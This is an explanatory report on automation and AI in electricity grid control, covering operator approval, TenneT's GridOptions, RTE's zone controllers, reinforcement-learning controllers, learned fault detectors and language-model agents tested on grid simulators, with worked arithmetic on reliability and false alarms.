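Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI can handle variation that resembles its training data, but a crisis in a network may have causes that nobody had thought of, and small faults can spread through interdependent equipment. In a new situation, software may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Drawing on technical reports from the standards body ISO, they conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

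Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress narrows people's attention and leads to more misjudgements in a crisis, and that AI advice can make matters worse by adding to the stream of alerts. But people can still interpret the context and change their idea of what the problem is. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore want people and AI to share the work, in a division that can change with the situation.

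Their rule about restoration conflicts with the evidence from FLISR on distribution lines, where waiting for approval typically made the results worse. But "restoration" covers very different jobs. Supplying 1,000 customers from a neighbouring line follows a known plan, and a mistake usually does limited damage. Restarting a region after a blackout means bringing back power stations and load piece by piece, in an order that depends on what still works. If the need for approval depends on how much harm an error could do, restarting a region requires it, but rerouting a distribution line often does not unless someone may be touching the line.

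### GridOptions

TenneT's control room has a tool called GridOptions, which looks for ways to relieve congestion by rearranging substations and is designed to leave the decision with the operator. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission company.

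Inside a substation, lines connect to heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically, which changes how power divides among the surrounding lines. This is much cheaper than paying producers to cut output, but there are too many combinations for a person to explore.

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a first version for part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt network with nine controllable substations. Operators use it in the evening, when they check the next day's plans, so it can take about an hour. It works as follows:

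1. **Flows.** The software calculates the flow on every line for each permitted arrangement and each period of the next day, both with all equipment working and after the loss of any one part. It uses a fast approximation and allows at most three open couplers.
2. **Filtering.** It keeps arrangements that stay within the limits for a long time.
3. **Sequences.** It links these arrangements into plans for the whole day. Each plan has a cost that combines line loading, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching. The software varies the weight of each item many times and finds the cheapest plans each time.
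4. **Selection.** It groups similar plans and picks 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
5. **Full check.** It recalculates the selected plans with the detailed simulator that TenneT uses in its normal operations, and displays the results.

None of these steps uses machine learning. The operator sees each plan's highest line loading through the day and the number of substations to change. The operator then makes the final choice, perhaps using information that arrived after the calculation. Operators prefer to leave all the couplers closed if that is feasible.

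Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe this as giving evidence for and against a range of options, where other tools give a single recommendation to accept or reject. They expect it to reduce both excessive trust in the software and excessive distrust. Viebahn and colleagues report that the tool's plans are significantly better than making no changes to the substations, and better than the plans operators already knew. These comparisons evaluate only the plans, so TenneT would have to compare operators' choices with and without the tool to find out whether it improves their decisions.

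*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) treats consecutive hours with the same grid arrangement as one block. This leaves few enough combinations for a computer to find every plan that no other plan beats on all counts, within set limits on switching and open couplers. On data from a highly congested day on the Dutch network, the search took under three minutes once the flow calculations were ready. It found plans with little switching and no overloads that a standard trial-and-improvement search had missed.

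Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare their method with GridOptions. Their flow calculation also leaves out voltage, so a plan that avoids overloads could still raise the voltage, as reconnecting lines did in Spain before the blackout.

### Language models for the control room

Genie, a generative AI program from the software company OATI, is meant to scan the California ISO's reports of out-of-service equipment and summarize them. Engineers had been searching the reports for keywords and then calculating how each outage might affect supply. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that the California ISO was about to start a pilot, so there were no results yet. If the analyses proved reliable, the company might consider automating more.

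The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) has proposed eGridGPT (Electric Grid Generative Pretrained Transformer), a language-model assistant that an operator could question. It would interpret data and procedures and test possible actions on a simulated copy of the network, leaving the decision to the operator. eGridGPT is a research proposal and is not in live use.

Kibaek Kim of Argonne National Laboratory and colleagues worked on GridMind, in which a language model answers questions typed in ordinary language by calling conventional programs for power flow and contingency analysis. The numbers come from those programs, not from the language model. In tests on standard model networks, GridMind reached correct solutions with every language model the researchers tried. The tests measured calculations on simulated networks, so they provide little evidence of what an operator would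 do with the answers during an alarm flood.

### Time and grounds to refuse

Supporters of full automation can accept that operators know things the software doesn't and still question the value of an operator's approval. Giving operators the final decision adds little if they have no time to consider it or no grounds for refusing.

Suppose a controller proposes 200 actions in a 12-hour shift, one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, and a proper check takes three minutes. The checks would fill ten of the twelve hours. An operator who gives each proposal ten seconds needs only about half an hour, but a wrong one turns up once in five shifts, after hundreds of good ones. If this operator also refuses one good proposal in 100, they will refuse about ten good proposals for every wrong one that turns up, even if they catch the wrong one.

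Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm the error would cause. Delaying ten attempts to close a breaker is justified if it saves a crew's lives. But if a plan would only shorten an outage by a few minutes, ten delays may do more harm than the error would have.

The operator needs information that the controller lacks. For example, a radio message from a field crew can give the operator good reason to refuse to close a breaker. But if the operator and the controller both rely on the same faulty state estimate, the operator is likely to approve the controller's mistake.

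GridOptions does fairly well by these standards. Operators use it the evening before, can compare alternatives, and may know things that its forecasts leave out. However, the software discards all but 20 or 30 plans before anyone sees them, so operators can choose only from those that remain.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, point out that advice from GridOptions goes only from the software to the operator. They propose letting the operator steer the search too. The evening before, the operator could fix the arrangement of one substation and ask for new plans around it. After an unexpected outage, the operator would name the affected region and give the software less than five minutes to search it. This gives the operator a say before the software has narrowed the choice, although five minutes leaves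 little time to question the result. The proposal draws on two sessions in TenneT's control room, and the paper leaves usability tests to later work.

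## The case for local automation instead of a central controller

RTE, which runs the French transmission network, has automated one routine operator decision without using a central computer. When wind and solar farms threaten to overload the lines in a small area, a controller that covers only that area reduces their output without human approval. RTE had 18 of these controllers at the end of 2024, according to its *Safety Report 2024* (2025).

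Engineers who favour local automation agree with supporters of a central AI controller that people are too slow for some of the work. But they would place each decision close to the equipment it affects and leave the centre to set limits and goals.

### Why decide near the equipment

Local devices, such as generator governors, keep working without a link to the control centre. A central controller that loses contact with a substation can no longer monitor or control it, and a storm that brings down power lines may bring down communication lines too.

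Local control can also react sooner, partly because the calculation is smaller. *Hierarchical Distributed Voltage Regulation in Networked Autonomous Grids* (2018), a paper with three NREL co-authors, treats a large network as a set of "autonomous grids", cells that each optimise themselves when isolated and join in a common optimum when connected to others. It divides the calculation among the cells, under a coordinating layer. In simulation, this method reached a solution more than ten times faster than the centrally coordinated version. The cells still exchanged information, so the result is better evidence for dividing up the calculation than for leaving each cell to itself.

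Local automation also limits how much a single mistake can affect. A controller that commands 11 wind and solar sites can wrongly shut down only those 11, while a central controller can shut down every site in the country. This argument holds only if different controllers make their mistakes independently.

*Towards Organic Distribution Systems* (2021) takes the idea of local automation furthest. It proposes distribution networks that configure, organise, optimise and repair themselves through autonomous control modules in the network and in people's homes. This is a research programme, and the paper reports that nobody had yet integrated control at the two levels.

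### How RTE's zone controllers work

Wind and solar farms seldom reach full output, so a network built to carry all of it would be partly unused for most of the year. In its ten-year plan, RTE (2025) says that for five years it has built less and instead paid producers to cut their output when lines would otherwise overload (curtailment). The French energy regulator, CRE, supports the policy. Its *Rapport Indicateurs smartgrids 2025* (2025) cites RTE's estimate that the policy made room for 18 gigawatts of new connections between 2021 and 2024 and saved about €1.8 billion of investment, while curtailment cost about €15 million a year.

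Those savings come from the policy, and the controllers help carry it out with less waste. Where there is no controller, RTE may still curtail by hand, before anyone knows whether the overload will happen. The energy lost to curtailment rose from about 230 gigawatt-hours in 2023 to about 375 in 2024, or 0.55 percent of onshore wind and solar output. RTE attributes the rise to this manual curtailment and to the growing number of wind and solar farms.

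RTE calls the devices New Adaptive Zone Controllers, or NAZA. Straub, Olaru and colleagues (2018), in *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment*, set out an early design for a zone of fewer than 30 network nodes. It repeats four steps every two seconds:

1. **Measure.** The controller reads the power flow on each line in the zone, the charge of any battery and the curtailment already in force.
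2. **Predict.** It calculates the flows over at least the next 45 seconds, because a curtailment order takes that long to have an effect. A battery responds in one second. The controller assumes that output and demand will keep changing as they have just done.
3. **Choose.** It looks for the cheapest set of orders that keeps every line within its limit. Engineers can set the costs so that it uses the battery before it curtails.
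4. **Act.** It sends the first of these orders, then measures again and recalculates.

This method is called model predictive control, and nothing in it is learned from data. The prediction relies on a table showing what share of each site's output flows over each line. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts is carrying 112, and a wind farm's factor for that line is 0.8. Cutting the farm's output by 15 megawatts takes 12 megawatts off the line. But if the farm's factor for a second line is −0.2, the same cut adds 3 megawatts there, so the controller has to check all the lines together.

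After an incident such as the loss of a line, the remaining lines may carry an overload only briefly, which leaves an operator little time to act. In an example from Straub and colleagues, a line can carry a 15-megawatt overload for one minute. Since curtailment takes 45 seconds, an operator would have 15 seconds to notice the overload, choose a response and send the order.

A battery gives the controller more time to act. *Robust MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines* (2018) simulated a zone in western France with a battery that could absorb 15 megawatts for two hours and a site where the controller could curtail another 30 megawatts. This version of the controller also measured line temperatures. According to *Projects for Digital Flexibilities to Optimize the Existing and Future Physical Infrastructure* (Ogasawara, Ohno and colleagues, 2026), RTE has since tested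 a battery function within NAZA during a trial called Ringo.

The control centre keeps the decisions that need a wider view or more time. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, a presentation of RTE's system, describes three layers:

| Layer | Time scale | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Control centre | Days to minutes ahead | Uses forecasts and a view of the whole network to take preventive action, coordinate the zones and give them set-points (targets) |
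| Zone controller | Seconds | Corrects overloads across about ten substations, following the set-points |
| Substation protection | Milliseconds | Protects people and equipment as a last resort |

A set-point might be the charge a battery should hold to leave room for extra power when the wind picks up. People are in command here, in Sharma and Pursiainen's sense. They could hardly review a new decision every two seconds. If the link to the centre failed, a zone controller could in principle keep following its last set-points, but it would still need working links to the substations and wind farms in its zone.

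CRE counted 3 controllers at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024, slightly below RTE's own figure. It has set RTE a target of 50 more from 2025 to 2028.

### What a local controller cannot see

The factors in a zone controller's table depend on the whole network. In *Certification of MPC-based zonal controller security properties using accuracy-aware machine learning proxies*, Houdouin, Ruiz and colleagues (2024) note that switching far outside a zone usually changes these factors, and that a large change close to the zone can redefine them completely. If the factor of 0.8 in the example had fallen to 0.5, the cut of 15 megawatts would remove only 7.5 megawatts and leave the line 4.5 megawatts over its limit. The controller would measure the remaining overload and order a further cut, but it would not detect an overload that its orders caused outside the zone.

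Local devices can also counteract one another even when each works as designed. When the network's voltage drops, tap changers on the transformers that supply customers automatically raise the customers' voltage again. Customers then draw more current, which RTE says slightly lowers the voltage of the whole area. If many tap changers do this at once on a weak network, they can help push it towards collapse. After an incident in January 1987, France introduced an automatic system that controls all the tap changers in an area according to the voltage measured at one point. This moved the decision from individual devices to the area, but not to a national centre.

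Enedis, the main French distribution company, has a scheme called Reflex that, like RTE's NAZA controllers, relies on curtailing wind and solar farms. CRE gave the two companies until 1 January 2026 to make Reflex and NAZA compatible, so that they would curtail as efficiently as possible.

Small solar installations are harder to control. Those on Enedis's low-voltage network grew from 5.5 gigawatts in 2021 to 11.5 in 2024, and most have no equipment for remote curtailment. CRE reports that in some places, curtailing the larger sites that do have it is no longer enough to clear the overloads. A central controller couldn't curtail installations without that equipment either.

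### Central and local control on the same network

*Tutorial on Congestion Control in Multi-Area Transmission Grids* (Belgioioso, Bolognani and colleagues, 2023) compares the two designs in simulation on a standard test network with 30 nodes and 41 lines. In one case a single controller ran the whole network, and in the other each of three areas had its own controller, which minimised that area's costs. In both cases the controllers repeatedly took measurements, calculated which changes to the generators would reduce costs and overloads, and made a small adjustment.

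Both designs brought the network within its limits, and both curtailed about 138 megawatts. But curtailment cost 81 percent more with three separate controllers than with a central one. None of the three took account of costs in the other areas, so they didn't cut power where it would cost least. Central control, however, made some areas bear much higher costs for the benefit of the rest, which would give those areas a reason not to take part.

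Belgioioso and colleagues also proved that the separate controllers will settle if each makes small enough adjustments. The safe size depends on how the areas affect one another, so someone who knows the whole network has to work it out. Smaller adjustments also make the controllers slower to follow changes in wind or demand.

The 81 percent figure probably overstates the cost of local control at RTE. The three areas in the simulation acted like separate companies, whereas RTE owns all its zones and can coordinate them through set-points. The simulation also included no link or controller failures, so it did not test the main advantages claimed for local control.

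*Subtransmission Grid Control via Online Feedback Optimization* (2022), an earlier simulation study by Ortmann, Maeght and colleagues, used a model of the real French network to test a controller on the Blocaux area, which has 31 nodes and 42 wind farms. The controller prevented overloads and curtailed generation only when a line reached its limit. But generators elsewhere kept their settings throughout, so the test could not show how neighbouring zone controllers would react to one another.

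*Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (Frost and Nieße, 2026) describes a simulated neighbourhood in which software agents manage wind turbines, solar panels and batteries, and a cyberattack makes one agent send false values. A central controller and a set of local ones both excluded that agent and brought the results back to normal. The local controllers sometimes needed more messages than the system exchanges in normal operation, because each could warn only its neighbours, which then warned theirs. They also often lacked the information to give the excluded agent's work to another agent, which a central controller could do. However, only an agent failed in this test, and the controllers themselves kept working.

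### One failure or a hundred

Suppose a single central controller manages all 100 zones of a country's power system and is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, or 8.76 hours a year. All 100 zones lose automatic control whenever it is down, for a total of 876 zone-hours a year.

If each zone has its own controller, also unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, the expected loss is still 876 zone-hours. But if the controllers fail independently, the chance that all 100 are down at a given moment is 0.001 to the power of 100, which is effectively zero. At least one is down about 9.5 percent of the time, and two or more are down only about 0.5 percent of the time.

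Spreading out the failures matters because operators can take over one zone by hand, but not 100 at once. At two minutes per zone, the last of 100 zones would wait more than three hours. Overload protection on RTE's larger lines disconnects an overloaded line after 20 minutes at most, and that disconnection may start a cascade.

However, assuming that each local controller is available as often as a central one may make the local design look better than it is. A grid company can more easily afford a backup for one central controller than for 100 local ones. With local controllers, it would also have to find and repair 100 times as many breakdowns.

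The assumption that the controllers fail independently is a bigger problem. If all 100 controllers run the same software, a faulty update or an expired security certificate could stop them together. The table shows what happens when some of the 8.76 hours come from a shared defect.

| Arrangement | Zone-hours lost per year | Hours per year with all 100 zones down |
|---|---|---|
| One central controller | 876 | 8.76 |
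| 100 local controllers, independent failures | 876 | Practically 0 |
| 100 local controllers, a tenth of downtime shared | 876 | 0.88 |
| 100 local controllers, all downtime shared | 876 | 8.76 |

If even a small part of the downtime is shared, simultaneous outages increase from almost none to nearly an hour a year. If all of it is shared, the local design loses its advantage. The outages could also come at worse times than these averages suggest, because a defect that appears only at very high wind output would stop the controllers just when many zones needed them.

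A wrong setting can do the same damage even when everything keeps running. Before the Iberian blackout, wind and solar plants across Spain correctly followed the same fixed-ratio rule for reactive power, and together they let the voltage rise.

Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk of a shared defect only if their products share few underlying components. LF Energy (2025), an open-source software organisation, reports that RTE runs its new substation protection and control programs, which come from several suppliers, on one common platform called SEAPATH. The first substation has run smoothly since the end of 2023, and RTE plans 100 by 2030. A serious defect in the platform could affect every supplier's programs at once. A grid company can limit this risk by installing each update in a few zones first, though it must then run different versions side by side for a while.

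Testing can find some shared defects before installation. RTE wants to estimate the probability that a zone controller will prevent overloads across a wide range of weather, but dangerous cases are rare and each simulation takes a long time. Houdouin and colleagues therefore trained a statistical model to predict the outcomes and ran a full simulation only when its prediction was uncertain, which let them cover more than 125,000 cases with 100,000 simulations. They estimated a probability of about 0.90 for an invented zone with five lines. This figure does not measure NAZA's safety, because their simulator could not include the real controller. They replaced it with a simple rule that picked the amount of curtailment partly at random.

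## How well learned controllers and fault detectors perform

The case for a central AI controller assumes that AI makes routine decisions well. Researchers have tested controllers that learn by trial and error, fault detectors trained on examples of faults, and language models that operate grid simulators. Almost all of these tests were run in simulation, and the results depend heavily on how closely the test conditions resembled the training conditions.

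### Controllers trained by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. A beginner can't practise on a real network, so researchers use a simulator. Their standard test is Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that ran from 2019 to 2023. Each step usually stands for five minutes and works as follows:

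1. **State.** The controller receives the load on each line as a share of the line's limit. It may also receive the arrangement of each substation, the output of generators and the demand of customers.
2. **Action.** It can do nothing, switch a line in or out, or rearrange the connections inside a substation, which is the kind of change GridOptions proposes to TenneT's operators. Some versions also allow changes in generation.
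3. **Outcome.** The simulator calculates the new flows. Overloaded lines may trip, which can start a cascade.
4. **Score.** The run ends early if the grid collapses. The survival score is the share of the steps completed.

Switching is attractive because it is cheap. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) point out in *Power Grid Topology Control* that it uses circuit breakers the network already has, and that these can often operate tens of thousands of times.

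*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, August 2026) reports one of the strongest results, on a small competition grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 5 generators. The grid allows 405 switching actions, about half of them duplicates. A full run lasts four weeks (8,064 steps), but a controller that never acts lasts about three days.

The controller is modeled on AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go. It acts only when the load on a line exceeds 98 percent of the line's limit. It then simulates up to 250 sequences of possible actions and picks the first action of the sequence that keeps the grid running longest. A neural network learns to predict these choices so that later searches can start with the more promising actions.

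| Controller | Average share of the four weeks survived |
|---|---|
| Never acts | 10.5% |
| PPO (a common reinforcement-learning method), changing generation | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching | 40.3% |
| PPO, switching, with tuned rewards and hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style, original reward | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero-style, reward of 1 per step survived and 0 on failure | 98.4% |

The last figure, 98.43 percent, is the average of the peak results from four training runs. It slightly overstates the controller's performance, because a utility has to choose a version before it knows which one will do best.

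A survival score of 98 percent also doesn't mean that 98 percent of the runs succeeded. The average run fell 127 steps short, with a standard deviation of 515 steps. An average and a spread of that size require a minimum share of runs to have ended early:

127² ÷ (127² + 515²) ≈ 0.06

At least roughly one in 17 four-week runs failed, which would mean a collapse about every 16 months. The test grid is under far more strain than a real one, so this rate is not a forecast for real grids. But a utility would need a much better record before letting such a controller run unsupervised.

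Zetto and colleagues conclude that "pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient". Their controller relies on human choices, including the 98 percent threshold and the pass-or-fail reward. It learned fastest when it received only the line loads, and extra data did not improve its results. A version that searched without guidance from a neural network still survived about 90 percent of the time and needed the least training. They suggest that the controller's skill may come more from the search and physics-based rules than from what the network learned. Programs without reinforcement learning also took several top-three places in the competitions. If they are right, much of the performance comes from fast simulation, which a control room could use to advise operators without letting a learned controller make decisions.

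### Larger grids and missing tests

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tried the same task on three increasingly difficult grids. In their method, one neural network predicts how heavily the worst line would be loaded after each possible action. The software keeps the most promising actions, up to 512 on the larger grids, and a second network helps choose among them. The hardest grid has 118 nodes, and an opponent can disconnect up to three of its lines at a step.

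| Grid | Possible actions | Plain PPO | Dogoulis and Cordy's method | Specialised competition program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 209 | 83% | 100% | Not available |
| 36 substations, with maintenance outages | 66,978 | 69% | 88% | Not available |
| 118 nodes, with maintenance and forced outages | 73,357 | 6% | 22% | 36% |

The percentages are shares of a seven-day run. On the hardest grid, plain PPO lasted about nine hours and the best program lasted two and a half days. The best program was adapted from a competition winner that could both switch and change generation, but in this test it could only switch. Each result comes from only five test weeks, so the perfect score on the smallest grid doesn't show that the method never fails there. Even the slowest program on the hardest grid took less than a tenth of a second per step, so speed was not an obstacle.

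The opponent makes the last test harsher than ordinary operation, but in other ways the tests are easier than control-room work. The survival reward doesn't depend on meeting the N-1 rule, so a controller can get the full reward on a grid that would collapse if it lost one particular line, as long as that line stays in service. The search also tries its actions on a simulator of the same grid on which they are then scored. On a real network, it would depend on a state estimate that may be wrong and a model that may not include recent repairs.

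Tests that run in five-minute steps also miss fast events. In the Iberian blackout, 27 seconds passed between the loss of the Granada transformer and the opening of the last connection to France. A controller that received only line loads would have had no data on the rising voltage, and reconnecting lines would have seemed like a way to reduce those loads. The tests do not model repair crews working on the lines either.

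### Learned fault detection and location

Relays already detect most short circuits within milliseconds. Learned methods are meant for jobs that relays do less well, such as locating a fault along the line or detecting one that draws too little current to trip a breaker. A few are in use. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), by PSRC, a committee of protection engineers, lists as an existing application a neural network that detects whether an arc has died out, so that the breaker doesn't reclose too early. It lists the detection of high-resistance faults, which draw little current, as an emerging application.

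In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025) simulated a 90-kilovolt network in which eight relays send data to a control centre. Each relay measures current and voltage on each of the three phases (the conductors of an alternating-current line), which makes 48 channels in all. The neural network learns from 50-millisecond windows of this data, each with 320 samples per channel, or 15,360 numbers.

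The researchers simulated 9,022 faults with varying line lengths, loads and fault positions. They cut the recordings into about 207,000 overlapping windows and labelled each with its fault type or as having no fault. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are close to these labels. The researchers put all windows from the same fault into either the training set or the test set, because testing the network on near-copies of its training windows would inflate its score.

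The table shows what happened when data went missing. The F1 score falls with both missed and mistaken identifications, and its maximum is 1.

| Missing data | Identifying the fault type (F1) | Average location error (share of line length) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 7.8% |
| All voltages | 0.99 | 13.4% |
| All currents | 0.99 | 20.6% |
| One substation in the middle of the network | About 0.99 | 15.9% |
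| One of the three phases | 0.85 to 0.87 | About 9.8% |

On a 50-kilometre line, a 7.8 percent error is about 4 kilometres and a 20.6 percent error is more than 10. A repair crew can search 4 kilometres, but a controller that opens switches around the estimated location could isolate the wrong section with either error if the sections are short. Gaps of up to 20 milliseconds in the data made almost no difference.

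### Unfamiliar networks

That study used a single network layout. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by many of the same researchers, tests software on networks absent from its training. It includes four simulated networks, from 20 to 345 kilovolts. It measures detection by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fault windows and the share of fault-free windows that the detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

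Under familiar conditions, the detectors scored 0.83 to 0.95. On two of the four networks, they still missed 19 to 26 percent of the windows that contained a fault. After missing one window, they may still detect the fault in a later one, because each fault spans many windows and some contain only its first 5 milliseconds.

Random forest detectors, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, did much worse when operating conditions and fault settings changed on the same network. In several tests they reported a fault in nearly every window, which lowered their score to about 0.5. In one of these tests, a plain threshold on the current scored 0.92. Neural networks that read the raw waveforms mostly still performed well, scoring near 0.99 in some tests. The researchers had chosen the detector for each test by its results on familiar data, and this method selected the random forest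 in eight of twelve cases. A utility that chose its detector the same way could end up with one that performs poorly when conditions change.

Fault detection mostly still worked on entirely new networks, with scores of 0.87 to 0.98. It failed in some cases where the detector had data from only one end of the line and had trained at a very different voltage. Fault location worked poorly on new networks. With data from one end, the average error was 27 to 34 percent of the line's length, about as bad as always guessing the average position from the training data. Further training on the new network, with data from both ends, reduced the error to between 8 and 14 percent on the higher-voltage networks. Training from scratch on the new network did about as well, so the earlier training on other networks had little lasting benefit. A utility would have to simulate faults on its own network, and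 probably do so again after major changes to it.

Oelhaf and colleagues took their fault-free windows from just before and after faults, so their false-alarm rates don't measure how often a detector would mistake harmless switching for a fault. That matters a great deal if its alarms trigger action. Studies differ so much in such choices that *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) lists seven things a study must define for its results to be comparable, including the measurements available and how the model was trained and validated.

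### Inverters and faint faults

Solar farms and batteries connect to the network through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. A conventional generator feeds a large current into a short circuit, but an inverter's controls limit its current. According to *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025), this makes the usual method of locating faults, which uses voltage and current to calculate the distance to the fault, less effective.

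*Data-Driven Reduction of Fault Location Errors in Onshore Wind Farm Collectors* (2025) describes a neural network that corrects a conventional formula's estimate of the distance to a fault. In simulations of a real wind farm's cables, this reduced the location error by 76 percent compared with existing methods. Because the network starts from the formula's estimate, the design depends less on learning than a network that starts from raw data.

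Phung, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks*, looked for the cause of the remaining errors. Their software identifies the type of fault from voltages at a few points, measured just before the fault and at one instant during it. When the fault has a high resistance, the dip in voltage at a sensor is approximately

dip ≈ κ ÷ R

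where R is the resistance of the fault and κ depends on the positions of the sensor and the fault. Doubling the resistance halves the dip. Once the dip is about as small as the sensor's own error, no software can reliably tell one type of fault from another.

On a small test network with three sensors of a common accuracy class, the software correctly identified 98 to 100 percent of faults below 1 ohm, 85 percent of those between 10 and 32 ohms, and 66 percent of those between 32 and 100 ohms. In a simulation without measurement error, it correctly identified nearly all of them. Better sensors would therefore help more than a better model, at least for this task.

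In the same study, software trained on a public set of simulated faults without solar power or batteries still identified 89 to 90 percent of faults after these sources were added, compared with about 91 percent when training had included them. These figures are for the best choice of input data, and accuracy fell more with other choices. Losing one of three sensors lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points, and losing two lowered it to between 68 and 80 percent on average.

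The tests covered fault resistances only up to 100 ohms, but some faults to ground have resistances of several thousand ohms. Von Meier's operators gave a broken conductor jumping on the ground as their example of something a computer would miss, and such a fault may be well outside the tested range. Phung and colleagues also tested their software only on cases in which a fault had occurred, so their accuracy figures don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm.

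### Three faults in 2.88 million checks

False alarms matter because real faults are rare. Suppose a detector checks each of a utility's 2,000 line sections once a minute, or 2.88 million times a day in total, and three real faults occur each day. If the detector catches 99 percent of the faults and gives a false alarm in only 0.01 percent of the other checks, it will raise about 288 false alarms a day and about three true ones.

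The detector will then give about three true alarms and 288 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in a hundred is correct. For 90 percent of alarms to be correct, it could give only about one false alarm every three days, which requires a false-alarm rate near one in nine million.

Published accuracy figures are little help in estimating such a rate. *A Learning-based Hybrid System Approach for Detecting Contingencies in Distribution Grids* (Varmazyari and Nazari, 2025) reports 96 percent detection accuracy on a simulated 33-node network with inverters. That figure is typical, and it doesn't separate false alarms from missed events. If 4 percent of checks gave a false alarm, this utility would get 115,000 false alarms a day.

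Most tests are also too small to establish the rate a utility needs. The 2025 study by Oelhaf and colleagues had about 126,000 fault-free windows. Even if the windows were independent and a detector classified every one correctly, the test would show with 95 percent confidence only that the false-alarm rate was below one in 42,000. Showing a rate of one in nine million would take about 26 million fault-free checks without a false alarm. The utility in the example could collect that many in nine days by running the detector without letting it switch anything, but the trial should last long enough to include storms and planned switching.

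An operator who receives 288 false alarms a day, one every five minutes, will soon stop taking the alarms seriously. In a closed loop, each false alarm opens the switches around a healthy section. With 500 customers per section, that would cause 144,000 needless customer interruptions a day. A detector in a closed loop therefore needs either an extremely low false-alarm rate or confirmation from a second signal.

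Suppose the second signal is present in 95 percent of real faults and appears by chance in one in 1,000 fault-free checks. The controller acts only if both signals indicate a fault.

| Arrangement | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 2.97 | 288 | 1% |
| With an independent second signal | 2.82 | 0.29 | 91% |
| With a second signal, if a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that triggers both | 2.82 | 29 | 9% |

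Requiring a second signal to confirm each alarm prevents most false alarms only if the two signals fail for different reasons. Two programs that read the same faulty sensor will confirm each other's mistakes. Requiring confirmation also causes more missed faults, as it does when two relays must both signal a trip. The detector alone misses about one fault a month, while the combination misses one every six days.

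FLISR already looks for a fault only after a lockout, when there almost certainly is one. A learned program that located the fault after a lockout would avoid most of the false-alarm problem. But a broken conductor that draws too little current causes no lockout, so the utility would need other evidence, such as reports of lost supply from smart meters beyond the break.

A detector can also refer only its uncertain cases to a slower method. When Phung and colleagues set aside the 4 to 16 percent of cases in which their detector was least certain, its accuracy on the rest rose to 99 percent. High-resistance faults were overrepresented among the cases set aside, so the slower method, or a person, would get the hardest cases.

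### Language models that operate grid simulators

Large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next, are poor at calculating power flows unaided. In the July 2026 tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues gave several models the data for standard test networks and asked for the flow on every line. On a 118-node network, GPT-5.5 was wrong by an average of 99 megawatts per line. The error almost disappeared when it could call a conventional power-flow program, because that program did the calculation.

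The tutorial turns this into a design rule. The language model interprets the request and selects the programs to run, a trusted program does the calculations, and every number must pass a separate check before anyone receives it. GridMind, the assistant that answers questions by calling conventional programs, divides the work similarly.

Choosing a good action is harder than reporting a correct number. The tutorial tests this with GridDebugAgent, an agent (a language model that uses software tools over many steps) built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Most of the 39 test cases had problems such as an overloaded line, a voltage outside its limits, or a network that the power-flow program could not solve. The agent examined the network, tried a change, ran the power flow again, and repeated this until the problem was gone or it ran out of attempts. For comparison, the language model alone could propose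 one repair without the simulator.

| Test network | Repaired by the model alone | Repaired by the agent with a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| 30 nodes | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| 57 nodes | 0 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

The agent repaired 17 of the 39 cases, or 44 percent, and roughly halved the total number of limit violations. Its success rate fell from 62 percent on the smallest network to 23 percent on the largest, where it often ran out of attempts. All of these networks are tiny compared with a real grid company's. A case counted as repaired if no violations remained, even if the agent cut customers' load to achieve this, so a utility wouldn't always accept the repair.

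Newer models do well on some related tasks. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) tests whether agents can study how a network behaves in the moments after a fault. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each completed the study in 70 to 100 percent of ten attempts, typically in 6 to 12 minutes. A small model with freely available weights never completed it. Ten successes out of ten are weak evidence of reliability, because a model that fails a quarter of the time would achieve that in about one of every 18 sets of ten attempts.

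*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, September 2026) tests models on a task closer to an operator's job. It gave seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 46 cases on each of two networks. In every case the network had too little reactive power and the power-flow program found no solution. The models could adjust generator voltages, switch reactors and capacitors, and change transformer settings, one small step at a time.

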